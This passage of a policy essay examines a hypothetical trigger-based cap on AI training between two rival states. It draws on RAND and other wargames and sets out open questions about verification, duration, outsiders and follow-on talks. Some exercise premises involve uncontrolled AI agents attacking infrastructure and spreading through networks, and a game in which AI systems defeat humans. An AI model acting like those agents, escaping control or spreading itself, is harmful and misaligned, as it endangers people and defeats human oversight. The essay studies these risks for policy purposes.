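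China's leaders face no competitive elections in which voters could punish them for breaking a promise. Party elites could in principle punish them, but this would reassure other states only if they could see the danger to the leader. Some American officials have also publicly committed themselves against a pause. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He would have to take that back before Washington could promise a cap, and the same audiences that punish broken promises would make it awkward for him to do so.

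### What players did in crisis exercises

No rival states have ever had to keep a promise like the one between A and B, so researchers use role-play. Girven, who works on RAND's series of these exercises, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios about AGI, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. In a typical run, 10 to 16 people spend two hours acting as the president's senior national security officials, and the situation changes halfway through.

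Smith and colleagues ran the cyberattack scenario four times starting in spring 2025, with 11 to 14 players each time. It opens with an attack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, investigators conclude that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading through the world's networks. Players in every run wanted to cooperate with China. They also said that a back channel to Beijing on this danger would have to be in place beforehand, because governments could not set one up in time.

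*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of RAND's *Two Moonshots* scenario, in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months and an American company then claims to have reached it. Players who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. Those who worried most about falling behind wanted to hold China back or speed up American work. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would keep a lasting advantage wanted to bypass the government's normal procedures. If real officials split the same way, whether a cap held would depend on which of them were making the decision when the trigger came.

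*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants that studied a pandemic beginning with the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. This scenario is closer to a trigger based on an incident than to one based on a measured speed-up in AI progress, since people would be falling ill before anyone agreed on the cause.

Exercises by other groups often include players for foreign governments.

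| Exercise | Set-up | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* | 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers; set in 2026 | Within about an hour, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of an invasion of Taiwan |
| Intelligence Rising, in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) | Teams play governments and AI companies; 43 games over four years | Companies raced, and governments that fell behind sometimes turned to force |
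| Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* | Players represent American agencies and China, with incomplete intelligence about Chinese AGI | Teams struggled to check the intelligence and to choose a proportionate response |

Two games by the AI Futures Project came closer to testing an agreement, by one player's account. In the first, a capable American government that feared AI led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the worried government was China's, and the game began about nine months before superintelligence. China had less computing power and nothing that the United States wanted. It could not even win over Brazil, which was afraid to oppose Washington, and the AI systems won. The organisers decided which government would be worried, so the games provide no evidence of how likely either government is to worry. They suggest that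 an agreement needs the support of the country leading in AI, and that nine months before superintelligence is late to start seeking it.

Role-play is good at showing what people in a crisis ask for and find missing. All four cyberattack groups asked who was responsible and found no reliable channel to Beijing. Role-play can't show how often governments would keep a promise, because the players risk nothing and the organisers choose the players and the facts. In the RAND scenario, officials learn for certain within a week that AI agents caused the attack, which real governments might not. Nobody in those four runs played China, and the players began with relations much as they were in 2025, without a signed cap to honour or break.

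A better test would give some groups a signed trigger agreement and others only a hotline, have experts on China play the opposing team, and count how many groups kept the cap. RAND's plan to give later groups ready-made response plans to criticise partly does this. CNAS recommends an exercise on when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, but that would test coercion rather than an agreement.

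### What A and B would still have to settle

Suppose A and B have adopted a default cap, deposits and a limited escape clause. Their evaluators now report that AI systems did 52% of A's frontier research last month. Some of the bargaining is over, but four questions remain.

| Question | What they can settle early | What remains for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Was the trigger met? | How to count research, who decides, how sure they must be, the deadline | Disputed facts in A's records |
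| How long does the cap last? | First period, number of extensions, what happens without a decision | Whether the danger has passed |
| What about outsiders? | Rules for training abroad, chip exports, which governments to call | How to stop a particular project |
| What follows? | Date, place, delegates, agenda, the rule if talks fail | The terms themselves |

CNAS warns that AGI may not arrive as a distinct or observable event, and the same could be true of AI reaching any given share of research. If A's staff approved each step of the work, A might put AI's share at 47%. The states can't prevent disputes over the figure, but they can decide in advance whether such approval counts as human work and give the evaluators five days to rule. Governments could begin with something similar now. The Center for American Progress wants Washington to propose to Beijing an "AI red phone", a shared definition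 of the "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down, and a date for a working group to meet.

The two governments have to decide whether they would rather risk the cap ending too early or lasting too long. If both must agree to extend it, A will probably refuse and resume training on day 91. If it lasts until a panel calls the systems safe, A could wait for years, because nobody knows how to prove that. They could let the panel extend the cap once, by 90 days, and require both governments to agree to any further extension. Six months would give the evaluators time to examine the systems, but would not settle whether they were safe.

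States outside the agreement matter less at first because, by Finke's four-month minimum, a newcomer starting from nothing could not finish a frontier data centre within 90 days, though it could during an extension. Countries that already have large data centres could go ahead sooner, and so could A's own companies if they rented computers abroad. A and B can agree early to count foreign training by their own companies towards the cap. Persuading a third government to stop a nearly finished run would still take diplomacy at the time, and A and B might disagree about how hard to push if that government is an ally of one of them.

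The talks about what follows the cap would be the hardest, and A would keep advancing during them. The cap limits new training runs, but A's existing systems could go on designing better algorithms, so A might increase its lead even if it complied fully. MacAskill's convention would have the same problem unless its pause also covered research. A and B could address this early by capping the computing power that A uses for automated research, though inspectors would find that harder to check than a training run.

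The two states can also agree in advance on what happens if the talks fail, and that rule shapes the bargaining from the first day. A can wait if the cap would lapse, and B can wait if it would continue, at least until A decides to leave. In the earlier example, an equal split gave each state 5 while A could get 7 by racing, so a rule that keeps the equal split helps B only while leaving is slow or costly for A. A notice period would slow A's exit, and a deposit would make it costly. When they sign, the states can't settle how to divide the wealth and military power that automated research might bring, because neither knows how much there will be or which of them will have it.
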